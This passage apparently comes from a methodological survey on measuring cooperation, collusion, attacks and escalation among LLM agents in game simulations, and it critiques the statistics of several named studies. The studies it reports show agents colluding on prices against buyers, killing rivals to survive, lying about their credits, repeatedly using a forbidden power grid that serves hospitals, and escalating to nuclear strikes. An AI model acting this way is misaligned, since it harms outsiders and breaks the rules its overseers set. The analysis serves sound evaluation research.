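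*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round. Each contributed token became 1.6 tokens for the group, but if all seven agents shared one pot, the contributor got back only 0.23. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group could spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away. The prompt didn't tell agents what goal to pursue.

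Including 20 tokens for sanctions, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Gave 15 tokens or more | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% | 92% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% | 83% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% | 77% | 45.7 |
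| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% | 53% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% | 66% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% | 11% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% | 0% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% | 44% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% | 24% | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every non-reasoning model. People in the 2006 experiment that inspired the design averaged 18.3 tokens. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, while the other models had five runs each.

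Models with similar average contributions can behave very differently. The average was almost the same for o1-preview as for o3-mini at low effort, but about half of o1-preview's contributions were 5 tokens or fewer and most of the rest were 15 or more. The o3-mini agents mostly gave a moderate amount.

A higher contribution doesn't guarantee a better result. GPT-4o agents earned the most while contributing less than the other non-reasoning models. The o3-mini agents at high effort contributed 12.6 tokens but earned less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Contributions can't lower the group's total, but each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target.

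Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) found a similar gap in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*. Four agents played a ten-round public goods game with punishment, with or without one-word messages. With a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. The researchers attribute this drop to agents that signaled cooperation becoming targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, messages raised both contributions (from 55% to 100%) and payoffs (from 457.9 to 480). But when four agents share the pot equally, a multiplier of 4 returns each token in full to its giver, so contributing is no longer a sacrifice.

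The 2025 results from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are better evidence about OpenAI's early reasoning models in this game than about whether reasoning itself reduces cooperation. The contrast they found between reasoning and non-reasoning models held up in checks on two models, with changed game parameters and with a narrative prompt, but all their reasoning models came from OpenAI. Affonso later found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its reasoning ability did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in its ordinary version and 26.5% in its "thinking" version.

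### Trades and gifts

In more complex environments, researchers may count trades or gifts instead. A count of trades is weak evidence of cooperation, because a purely selfish agent also accepts a trade that benefits it. Gifts involve a sacrifice, but counting them leaves out how large they are and what the giver gets back.

In the trust game, a sender gives some points to a receiver, the software triples them, and the receiver decides how much to return. In experiments with people, senders give about 50% of what they have and receivers return about 37% of the tripled amount, just above the third that a sender needs to break even.

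In one version of this game, Xie and colleagues measure reciprocity as the correlation between the amounts sent and returned. A receiver that always returns a tenth of the tripled amount would have a perfect correlation, even though every sender loses 70% of what it sent. Measuring the share returned would show this loss.

They also use a gift-exchange game, in which an employer chooses a wage and a worker then chooses how much effort to make. They measure reciprocity as the extra effort a worker makes for each extra point of wages. This measure is zero for a worker that always makes the maximum effort, just as $p - q$ is zero for an agent that always cooperates.

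### Cooperation that harms outsiders

All of these measures count only the agents in the game. In a market, the agents may cooperate at the expense of buyers.

The usual benchmark for selfish play is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested whether Gemini Pro agents reach this equilibrium. In one game, two firms each choose a quantity $x_i$, and firm i earns $15x_i - x_i(x_1 + x_2)$. At the Nash equilibrium, each chooses 5 and earns 25. The agents started at 5, then one cut its quantity to 4 and the other followed. By round 5 both had settled on 3.75, which earns each firm 28.1, the most each can earn when both choose the same quantity.

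These payoffs also describe two sellers with no costs who face a market price of 15 minus their total output. In that market, cooperation raises the price from 5 to 7.5. The sellers together gain 6.25, but buyers lose about 22. Yao and colleagues call the agents' result the "social optimum," which is true only if buyers are left out.

In the resource allocation game, agents bid for shares of a resource and pay what they bid. Two agents that each value the whole resource at 2 would bid 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium and keep a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half of the resource but keeps 0.9, while whoever collects the bids receives 0.2 instead of 1. The agents learned to lower their bids together, but their prompt included an explanation that lower bids would help everyone and instructions to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish high ones. When they were instead instructed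 to maximize their profit for the current round only, they reached the Nash equilibrium. The lower bids show that the agents could carry out a cooperative strategy, but they don't show that the agents would have chosen one without advice.

Other market experiments also found prices above the competitive level. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 produced average prices 12% to 32% above the Nash level, and every firm earned at least its Nash profit. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), LLM sellers raised prices by 22% with two sellers, 36% with three and only 3% with five.

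High prices alone don't show whether sellers would punish one that undercut them, just as a high cooperation rate doesn't show whether an agent always cooperates or plays tit-for-tat. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained a small language model to set prices against different rivals. Agents trained against a rival that copied their prices learned to keep prices high. Some agents trained against a rival that undercut them learned to match its cuts. Both kinds of agent could earn nearly the full monopoly profit when they played against copies of themselves.

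To tell them apart, Tran and Yu duplicated a running market and forced one seller in the duplicate to cut its price by 10% for one period. Agents trained against the copying rival ignored the cut, so undercutting them was profitable. Agents trained against the undercutting rival could match the full cut, but a 10% cut became unprofitable in only four of nine training runs.

Whether this distinction matters depends on the purpose. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that high prices harm consumers whatever reasoning produced them. Tran and Yu reply, in effect, that breaking up an enforced cartel takes a different remedy from correcting agents that misread their market. A regulator would need to know both the price and how the agents react to a forced price cut.

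### Scoring reasoning and messages

Provoking an agent is one way to learn what its ordinary moves conceal. Another is to study its explanations and messages too, as Xie and colleagues do in M3-BENCH, a set of 24 games that they gave to 11 models and 50 people. Fixed rules score the actions. Claude Opus 4.5 scores each agent's short explanation of its move for qualities such as concern for others, self-interest and intent to deceive, and gives each message one of 15 labels, such as promise, threat or concession.

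Their main example is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent built on Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last. These are its scores out of 100:

| Rounds | Actions | Concern for others | Self-interest | Strength of commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 | 55 |
| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 | 22 |

The agent's cooperation rate is 90%. A rate for the last round alone would catch the defection, but only after it happened. The agent's explanations and messages changed in rounds 4 to 9, while it was still cooperating. Process scores can therefore add an early warning, though one illustrative game isn't enough to establish how often the warning would be right.

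The self-interest score is also hard to interpret because the prompt instructs agents to maximize their own total payoff and explain why their move does so. This encourages selfish explanations even from agents that cooperate. The judge sees an agent's moves along with its explanation, so agreement between the action and reasoning scores is not independent confirmation.

Xie and colleagues calculate the share of an agent's commitments that it keeps. This compares the agent's messages with its later actions, so it doesn't rely on the agent's explanations. However, an agent that promises nothing gets a perfect score, and the Kimi agent kept its wording vague about the final round. The measure works best alongside a count of the commitments the agent made.

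### Choosing a measure

The overall cooperation rate answers a narrow question: how often did these agents cooperate with this mix of opponents? Other questions need different measures.

| Question | Measure | What the experiment needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent cooperate with a stranger? | First-move rate | Unknown opponents, and only one round if future gains should play no part |
| Does it cooperate when nobody can retaliate? | Last-round rate | An end that the agent knows in advance |
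| Does it respond to how others treat it? | Reciprocity, separated from persistence | Opponents that sometimes defect, or a forced defection |
| How much does it give to the group? | Spread of contributions, with payoffs | A real cost to the giver |
| Does it return favors? | Share of each gift returned | Gifts of different sizes |
| Does it keep its word? | Share of commitments kept, with their number | Messages before moves |
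| Does its cooperation hurt anyone else? | Gains and losses of outsiders | Buyers or other affected parties in the accounts |

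## Counting attacks and other hostile acts

Under most of the measures in the previous section, refusing to help is the worst thing an agent can do. Some experiments also let agents hit, rob or kill one another, and researchers then report an attack rate. That rate depends heavily on whether they divide the number of attacks by runs, days, actions or opportunities, as in the earlier example of agents taking food.

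### Two agents without food

In Sugarscape, a simulation that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996, simple agents move around a grid and gather sugar to stay alive. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami put LLM agents in a similar world, a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 1 unit of energy per step if it stays put and 2 if it moves. A cell with food provides 50 units, producing offspring uses 150, and an agent that runs out of energy dies.

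Agents see a small area around them. They can give energy to other agents there, or "attack and kill" them and take their energy. The prompt gives these rules but no goal. At every step, the agent is prompted to state its thoughts and feelings and then choose a move. It can also share energy or attack without giving up that move.

The best-known result comes from trials with only two agents. They start next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and there is no food anywhere. An agent that stands still lasts 20 steps, and one that immediately kills the other and takes its energy lasts about 40. The agents don't know that there is no food, and in many trials they searched for it together until both ran out of energy.

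Masumori and Ikegami ran the trial with eight models, then repeated it with one sentence added to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." The table shows the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, with game sentence | Shared, with game sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
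| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |

Some attackers announced what they were doing. One sent the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

In another test, the researchers told single agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o agents complied in every trial when the route was safe, but in only a third when it led through deadly poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, which had attacked in half of the two-agent trials, went through the poison every time. The models therefore rank differently on the two tests, which matters for the later question of whether attacks show a survival instinct.

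### How much six trials can show

Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each model had six trials with each prompt. The published standard deviations support this. With the game sentence, GPT-4.1-mini agents shared 2.83 times per trial on average, with a standard deviation of 6.94. Six trials would give those values if agents shared 17 times in one trial and never in the other five.

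On that reading, GPT-4o agents attacked in five of six trials. The exact 95% confidence interval for their attack rate is about 36% to 99.6%. If the true rate were 36%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of five or more attacks in six trials, and if it were 99.6%, five or fewer would be equally unlikely. For the models that never attacked, the interval is 0% to 46%, so zero attacks in six trials is weak evidence that a model is peaceful.

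The effect of the game sentence is also uncertain. GPT-4o agents attacked in five of the six trials without it and one of the six with it. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the sentence had no effect. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the 12 trials have attacks, and in 74 of them at least five of those six trials are in the same condition. The p-value is therefore 74/924, or about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose agents attacked in three trials without the sentence and none with it, the p-value is 0.18. The sentence may well affect whether agents attack, but this experiment has too few trials to establish that.

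The evidence for differences between models is somewhat stronger. Comparing GPT-4o's five attacks with another model's zero gives a p-value of 0.015, although eight models allow 28 such pairwise comparisons. The same test shows no significant difference between either Gemini model and the models that never attacked.

Masumori and Ikegami's table doesn't support their claim that aggression emerged "exclusively in larger models." They count GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 among the larger models, and neither attacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lighter model in its family, attacked as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro. They attribute an attack rate of "over 80%" to the strongest models, but only GPT-4o reached it. They also write that Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking only under the default prompt, but in the table it stopped only when the prompt included the game sentence.

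### What goes into the count

In the two-agent trial, an attack is easy to recognize because the agent has to name a target on a separate line. A richer environment offers many ways to do harm. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 locations, where agents had over 120 tools for moving, talking, voting, writing and trading. Five copies of the town, each with ten agents, ran for up to 15 days. Four copies used a single model and the fifth used a mixture.

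The crime count includes punches, thefts of credits (the town's currency) and arson, but only if the act succeeds. It leaves out failed attempts, threats and lies.

The prompt described violence as criminal, but it also listed punching among the ways to gain influence, one of four needs that agents had to maintain. Some roles also encouraged conflict. The "conflict mediator" was supposed to use physical confrontations to create real stakes, and the "intel specialist" was supposed to take what it could. All five towns had the same roles, so the differences between them are still some evidence about the models, but the absolute number of punches is weaker evidence because some agents were following their assigned roles.

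A different definition would change which town looks best. The town run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, agents there asked for credits and claimed to have none when the town's ledger showed that they had some.

Published totals for the mixed town range from 237 to 600. Akkil and colleagues' table of violations by agent adds up to 237. IFLScience quotes a team summary that gives 352 crimes. A language model that classified every logged action flagged 600, because it also counted lies, failed attempts and notes in which agents merely mentioned a crime. Even the lowest total doesn't quite follow the definition, since it includes a threat by an agent called Kade. Comparing towns is only meaningful if all the totals come from the same method.

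### First strikes and retaliation

A simple count records one attack each for the agent that starts a fight and the agent that hits back. In the town run by Grok 4.1 Fast, an agent called Blackbox punched one called Anchor on the first day, and Anchor immediately punched back. About an hour later, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor answered with a threat. The crime count for this episode is three, one each for Blackbox, Anchor and Flora, although Anchor's crime was a response to Blackbox's punch.

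Kade, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, committed no crimes in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened the arsonist and robbed it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. Akkil and colleagues see this as evidence that an agent's behavior depends on its neighbors. A count of first strikes alone would have shown no change in Kade's behavior between the towns.

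A researcher can classify an attack as retaliation if the target attacked the attacker within a set number of earlier steps, and as a first strike otherwise. To calculate rates, first strikes should be divided by the number of opportunities an agent had to attack without recent provocation, and retaliations by the number of attacks it received.

Suppose two agents, A and B, meet 100 times. In one version, A strikes first ten times and B hits back every time. In the other, each strikes first ten times and neither ever hits back. Both versions have 20 attacks, ten by each agent, but the rates of first strikes and retaliation differ. In the first version, A's first-strike rate is 10% and B's is zero, while B retaliates against every attack. In the second, both agents have a first-strike rate of about 10% and never retaliate.

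The result depends on how far back the researcher looks. Before punching back, Anchor asked Blackbox, "Back for more?" This suggests an earlier quarrel, so Blackbox's punch may not have started the conflict.

In Masumori and Ikegami's experiment, each agent's prompt listed the agents that had attacked it, so the logs should contain the data needed to separate retaliation from first attacks. One agent explained its attack by noting that the other had already attacked it. Their attack rate counts trials with an attack, not individual attacks, so retaliation can't raise it, but the rate also doesn't show whether one agent attacked or both did.

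### Crimes per day, per agent and per action

News coverage of Emergence World focused on total crimes. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, reported 683 crimes in the Gemini town and 183 in the Grok town. These totals are not directly comparable because, as Gizmodo noted, the Gemini town lasted 15 days and the Grok town only four. Both towns averaged about 46 crimes a day.

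| Town | Crimes | Days | Crimes per day | Share of actions | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 15 | 45.5 | 5.3% | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | About 4 | 45.8 | 4.6% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0% | 10 |

The two violent towns, Gemini and Grok, had almost the same number of crimes per day, but which ranks higher depends on whether the rate is per agent or per action. All ten Gemini agents survived, and they committed an average of about 4.6 crimes each per day. The Grok agents would have had the same rate if all of them had lived for four full days, but agents died during the run, so their actual rate was higher. Per action, the Gemini agents committed slightly more crimes.

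The total number of actions includes harmless ones such as waving and writing in a diary, so when crimes are divided by actions, an agent that writes more diary entries lowers its crime rate without committing fewer crimes. In the mixed town, the agents Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, committed 114 and 102 violations, but their rates were 7.8% and 3.1% because Mira took more than twice as many actions.

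The GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes because its agents did very little of anything. They didn't do what was necessary to stay alive, and all ten died within a week. A crime rate should therefore be reported with a survival figure. The peace metric of Perolat and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it counts agents in play, but it covers only absences caused by hits.

Deaths also make the mixed town's crime curve harder to interpret. The curve rose quickly and then flattened, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behavior may have reached a natural limit or that the agents may have developed restraint. But according to the summary quoted by IFLScience, the curve flattened when seven of the ten agents died. Fewer living agents would commit fewer crimes even if the survivors were as violent as before. Plotting crimes per living agent would help distinguish these explanations.

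The mixed town also shows how much a model's average can depend on one or two agents. Flora and Mira, two of the three Gemini agents, committed 216 of the 237 violations, while the third committed three. The three Grok agents committed ten in 2,277 actions, a rate of 0.4% compared with 4.6% in the all-Grok town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of calmer neighbors. Roles may also explain part of it, since the three Grok agents held only three of the ten roles, and none of them was the conflict mediator.

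The researchers ran each type of town several times and found the same broad pattern, but they published figures from only one representative run of each. If the run is the unit of analysis, that gives one observation per type of town. These figures are good evidence that such different outcomes can occur, but they don't measure the typical size of the difference between models.

### Adjusting for how long agents live

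When agents die at different times, a researcher can divide each agent's hostile acts by the number of turns it was alive. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) do this in *Survival at Any Cost?*, which uses a simulation called DECIDE-SIM. Four agents built on the same model try to survive for 13 turns, and each loses one unit of power per turn. They can draw power from a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid. According to the prompt, survival is the primary goal, but the grid powers hospitals and homes, and using it is a major ethical violation.

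The lifespan-adjusted transgression rate of agent i is

$$r_i = \frac{k_i}{a_i}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of times the agent used the forbidden grid and $a_i$ is the number of turns it was active. Mohammadi and Yavari ran each condition ten times. In the scarce condition, agents start with 10 units each and the battery holds another 10. In the abundant condition, each agent starts with 30 units and can survive without taking anything. These are the results for five of the 11 models:

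| Model | Uses of the grid per run, scarce | Adjusted rate, scarce | Survival, scarce | Uses of the grid per run, abundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0 | 0.69 | 100% | 24.7 |
| o4-mini | 34.2 | 0.66 | 100% | 26.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.4 | 0.16 | 92.5% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.4 | 0.11 | 67.5% | 5.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1 | 0.00 | 45% | 0.3 |

The adjustment makes little difference here. Agents start with 10 units of power, so even one that never finds more lives for about ten of the 13 turns, and the adjustment can raise its rate by at most 30%. It would matter more in a simulation where some agents die on the first day and others live for weeks. The adjustment also means that using the grid can lower the measured rate of grid use, because each use provides enough power for ten more turns, which can enlarge the denominator.

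The raw counts, unlike the adjusted rate, show that agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash used the grid far more often than survival required. An agent needs 12.5 units to survive and is only 2.5 short in the scarce condition. Everyone lives if each agent takes 2.5 units from the battery, and a single use of the grid is also more than enough to cover an agent's shortfall. The Gemini agents used the grid nine times each on average in the scarce condition and about six times each in the abundant condition, where they needed no extra power.

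In DECIDE-SIM, using the grid harms people outside the game but does no direct harm to a rival agent. A transgression rate of 0.69 therefore measures how often agents broke a rule for their own benefit, and isn't comparable with the rate at which agents in other experiments attacked each other.

### Attacks and trades as food becomes scarce

Scarcity affects both parts of an attack rate, since hungry agents may have more reason to attack but also die sooner. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) tested whether agents cooperate most under moderate pressure. The title refers to a psychological law that people and animals perform best under moderate stress. Sixteen agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet lived on a small grid, where each turn they could gather food, move, attack, trade, train or rest. An attack injured its target and used up one of the attacker's tokens. Pasichnyk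 varied the upkeep, the amount of food each agent consumes per turn, and kept the food supply constant.

The first four columns of results below are the published ones. The last two divide the counts by the total number of actions.

| Upkeep | Turns | Total actions | Attacks | Completed trades | Attacks per 100 actions | Trades per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 648 | 76 | 11 | 11.7 | 1.7 |
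| 4 | 60 | 537 | 63 | 12 | 11.7 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 60 | 419 | 61 | 29 | 14.6 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 58 | 308 | 39 | 16 | 12.7 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 20 | 201 | 19 | 8 | 9.5 | 4.0 |

The number of attacks fell by three quarters between the lowest and highest upkeep. The total number of actions fell almost as steeply because agents died, and attacks stayed between about 10% and 15% of all actions. The drop in attacks is therefore weak evidence that hunger made agents more peaceful. Pasichnyk also attributes it to early deaths.

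Trades peaked at an upkeep of 5, both in total and per action, which fits the hypothesis. Agents with an upkeep of 7 made fewer trades in total than those with an upkeep of 2, but more than twice as many per action, so they traded more readily while they were alive.

Nearly every figure here comes from a single run. A second run at an upkeep of 2 gave similar results, with 85 attacks and 12 trades. Two earlier test runs, also with an upkeep of 2 and the same number of food and token sites, differed much more. One had 58 attacks and 37 trades, and the other had 10 attacks and 4 trades. The 37 trades exceed the supposed peak of 29. Because runs with such similar settings can differ this much, one run per level can't establish the shape of the curve.

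Pasichnyk also reports that attacks disappeared in a version where agents competed for mates instead of food. This result comes from one run of 40 turns, which also had a smaller grid, new roles and a way to send messages, so the lack of attacks could have several causes.

### Attacks when the attacker has the advantage

An agent with nobody nearby can't attack, however aggressive it is. In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues therefore divide the number of attacks by the number of opportunities, meaning cases in which an agent stands next to another. They ran 135 simulations of a Sugarscape world with 50 agents built on GPT-4o-mini. The winner of a fight takes all the loser's sugar, and the loser dies. The richer agent almost always wins, because the software only adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's sugar before comparing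 the totals. Agents don't know this rule and can't see how much sugar others have.

Moroni and colleagues then checked whether each opportunity was worth taking. They calculated the expected gain from an attack as

$$P(\text{win}) \times S_{\text{target}} - P(\text{lose}) \times S_{\text{attacker}}$$

where S is an agent's sugar, and compared it with the sugar in the best free cell that the attacker could see. Attacking was the better choice at 45.6% of opportunities.

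| | Opportunities | Attacks | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking was the better choice | 171,778 | 2,423 | 1.41% |
| Gathering sugar was at least as good | 204,641 | 2,098 | 1.03% |
| All | 376,419 | 4,521 | 1.20% |

Agents attacked more often when attacking was to their advantage, but the difference is small, and almost half of the attacks came when it was not. The published p-value is about 4 in 10<sup>27</sup>, but it was calculated as if every opportunity to attack were independent, even though many come from the same agents in the same run.

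The attack rate also varied with the gap between the two agents' sugar. It was about 2.6% when the attacker was ahead by more than 100 units, 0.8% when it was slightly behind, and 1.5% when it was behind by more than 100. Moroni and colleagues interpret this as a combination of agents sensing strength and acting out of desperation. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, because agents know their own sugar and one with a large reserve is usually richer than its neighbor. It could therefore have the advantage without estimating the neighbor's strength.

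An agent that attacks mainly when it is stronger is a danger to weak neighbors even when food is plentiful, while more food might stop an agent that attacks only when it is desperate. An overall attack rate of 1.2% could come from either kind of agent.

The attack rate also depends on what counts as an opportunity. The researchers did a separate count of only the decisions an agent made with at least one neighbor next to it. Agents chose to attack in 3,801 of these 49,790 decisions, or 7.6%. The number of opportunities is much larger, partly because it counts each neighbor separately and partly because it includes steps when an agent was walking to a distant cell and the software didn't ask it for a decision.

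Even a low rate per opportunity can add up to a high rate per run. If an agent attacks with probability p at each of n independent opportunities, the chance of at least one attack is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

In the trial without food, two agents that stand still for 20 steps have about 40 opportunities to attack. At Moroni and colleagues' rate of 1.2% per opportunity, at least one attack would occur in 38% of trials. Reaching GPT-4o's 83.3% would take a rate of only 4.4%. That is less than four times Moroni and colleagues' rate, although the original figures of 83.3% and 1.2% differ by a factor of about 70. The conversion is rough because real agents may become more aggressive as their energy runs out.

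## Measuring who backs down in a standoff

In a standoff, two agents want the same thing and a fight over it would hurt them both. An attack rate measures how often agents fight. To measure which agent gives way, researchers can use the yield rate, which is the number of times an agent backs down divided by the number of standoffs it faces. In Chicken, it is the share of rounds in which the agent swerves.

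### What to compare a yield rate with

A yield rate means little without a baseline, and the baseline depends on the payoffs. In the hawk-dove game described earlier, suppose the food is still worth 4 points but an injury now subtracts 6, so two agents that fight get −1 each on average. As before, an agent gets 4 for fighting one that yields and 0 for yielding to one that fights, and two agents that both yield get 2 each.

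If the other agent fights with probability $q$, the expected payoffs are:

$$\text{Fighting: } 4(1-q) - q = 4 - 5q$$

$$\text{Yielding: } 2(1-q) = 2 - 2q$$

These are equal when $q$ is 2/3, so the game has a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each agent chooses at random and fights with probability 2/3. Each agent yields a third of the time, and both fight in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of encounters.

The natural baseline in this game is therefore the equilibrium yield rate of 33%, not 0% or 100%. This rate changes with the stakes because, when an injury costs more than the food is worth, the equilibrium probability of fighting is the value of the food divided by the cost of the injury. With the injury cost of 8 used earlier, agents at equilibrium fight half the time, so a yield rate of 50% would be expected in that game but high in this one.

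The equilibrium is a prediction about self-interested agents that have no way to coordinate, and pairs that do coordinate can earn more:

| Pair | A yields | B yields | Both fight | Points per encounter (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the mixed equilibrium | 33% | 33% | 44% | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Each tosses its own coin | 50% | 50% | 25% | 1.25, 1.25 |
| They take turns yielding | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2, 2 |
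| A always fights, B always yields | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4, 0 |

The average yield rate is 50% in the last three pairs, although one pair fights in a quarter of encounters and another never does. A yield rate is easier to interpret alongside the share of encounters in which both agents fight and the split of points between them.

An agent does best in this game by doing the opposite of what its opponent does. A researcher can therefore check whether an agent yields too much or too little for its own good by comparing its choices with how often its opponents fought.

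In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) measured how often models "dare," or refuse to yield, in Chicken. Ten models played single rounds against one another, with 300 runs per pairing. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96% of rounds and had the lowest score, 69.6 out of 100. The 3B and 30B versions of the same model never dared and had the two highest scores, 87.5 and 87.3. Daring scores higher than yielding unless opponents also dare often enough, so the 8B model dared too often for this group. The paper doesn't print the payoffs, so readers can't compare these rates with the equilibrium.

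### Escalation ladders

International crises offer more choices than fighting or yielding. In 1965, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described these choices as a ladder with 44 rungs, from minor disputes to all-out nuclear war. Experimenters give each action on such a ladder a severity value. They can then calculate the severity of an agent's most extreme action, the average severity of its actions and how often it moved to a less severe one.

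Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used a ladder with 30 options, including these:

| Value | Option | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete Surrender | Withdraw unconditionally and pay reparations |
| −5 | Minimal Concession | Make symbolic gestures of restraint |
| 0 | Return to Start Line | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | Maximum Conventional Effort | Fight an all-out conventional war |
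| 125 | Nuclear Signaling | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | Strike a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
| 725 | Expanded Nuclear Campaign | Carry out several tactical strikes |
| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Final Nuclear Warning | Prepare a strategic strike and offer a last chance |
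| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | Attack the capital and population centers |

The order of the options and the distances between them are both judgments. On this ladder, threatening cities ranks above carrying out several nuclear strikes. Payne labels everything from 450 upward "tactical use," so the label also covers a state that threatens cities without firing anything. The step from all-out conventional war to a nuclear announcement is only 25 points, while the step from one strategic threat to the next is 100.

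### Payne's nuclear crisis simulation

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. State Alpha has better technology and more warheads, and State Beta has a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Both sides move at the same time. Each turn, a model assesses the situation and its opponent, then predicts the opponent's next action. Finally, it publicly signals what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which can differ from the signal. It sees the 30 options as verbal descriptions, without their severity values. After each turn, both sides learn what the other signaled and did.

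The simulation also includes accidents. When a model chooses an action at 125 or above, the software sometimes replaces it with an action one to three rungs higher. The software tells the model that this was an accident, but doesn't tell its opponent.

The models never chose any of the eight options from Minimal Concession to Complete Surrender. Their mildest action was Return to Start Line, which they chose 45 times (6.9% of the time). In 95% of games, at least one side reached 450 or above.

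GPT-5.2 changed the most between scenarios. Its median peak severity (the highest value it reached in a game) was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It lost all four games it played against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight games with a deadline.

The 95% figure has caused some confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to nuclear threats rather than nuclear use. Payne's paper gives 95% for both threats and use, with both sides signaling with nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The figure is a share of games, and one severe action is enough for a game to count. A LessWrong critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that no model chose actions at 450 or above more than 11% of the time.

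### Whether conceding could pay

The rules of the game gave the models little reason to concede, so the absence of concessions is weaker evidence about the models than it seems. According to Payne's appendices, the side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a state that concedes while its opponent does anything more severe loses territory. A side wins outright when its lead reaches 5 points. If time runs out first, the side with more territory wins.

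Payne's game lacks most of the structure of Chicken. One side's gain in territory is the other's loss, so compromising doesn't increase the two sides' combined gain. A side that matches its opponent's escalation loses no territory, although doing so wears down both sides' forces. The one clear equivalent of a crash is a turn in which both sides choose Strategic Nuclear War, which ends the game.

Another rule directly favors the use of nuclear weapons. Until one side takes an action at 450 or above, the software treats a threat against cities as if its value were only 350, so a state can't get the full territorial benefit of such a threat before then.

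The models didn't see the severity values, but they saw the territorial balance and the history of both sides' actions, so they could learn that restraint lost them territory. The prompts also discouraged restraint. All seven scenarios describe serious consequences for losing or backing down, such as allies defecting or the government falling. The first-strike scenario's prompt includes the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations."

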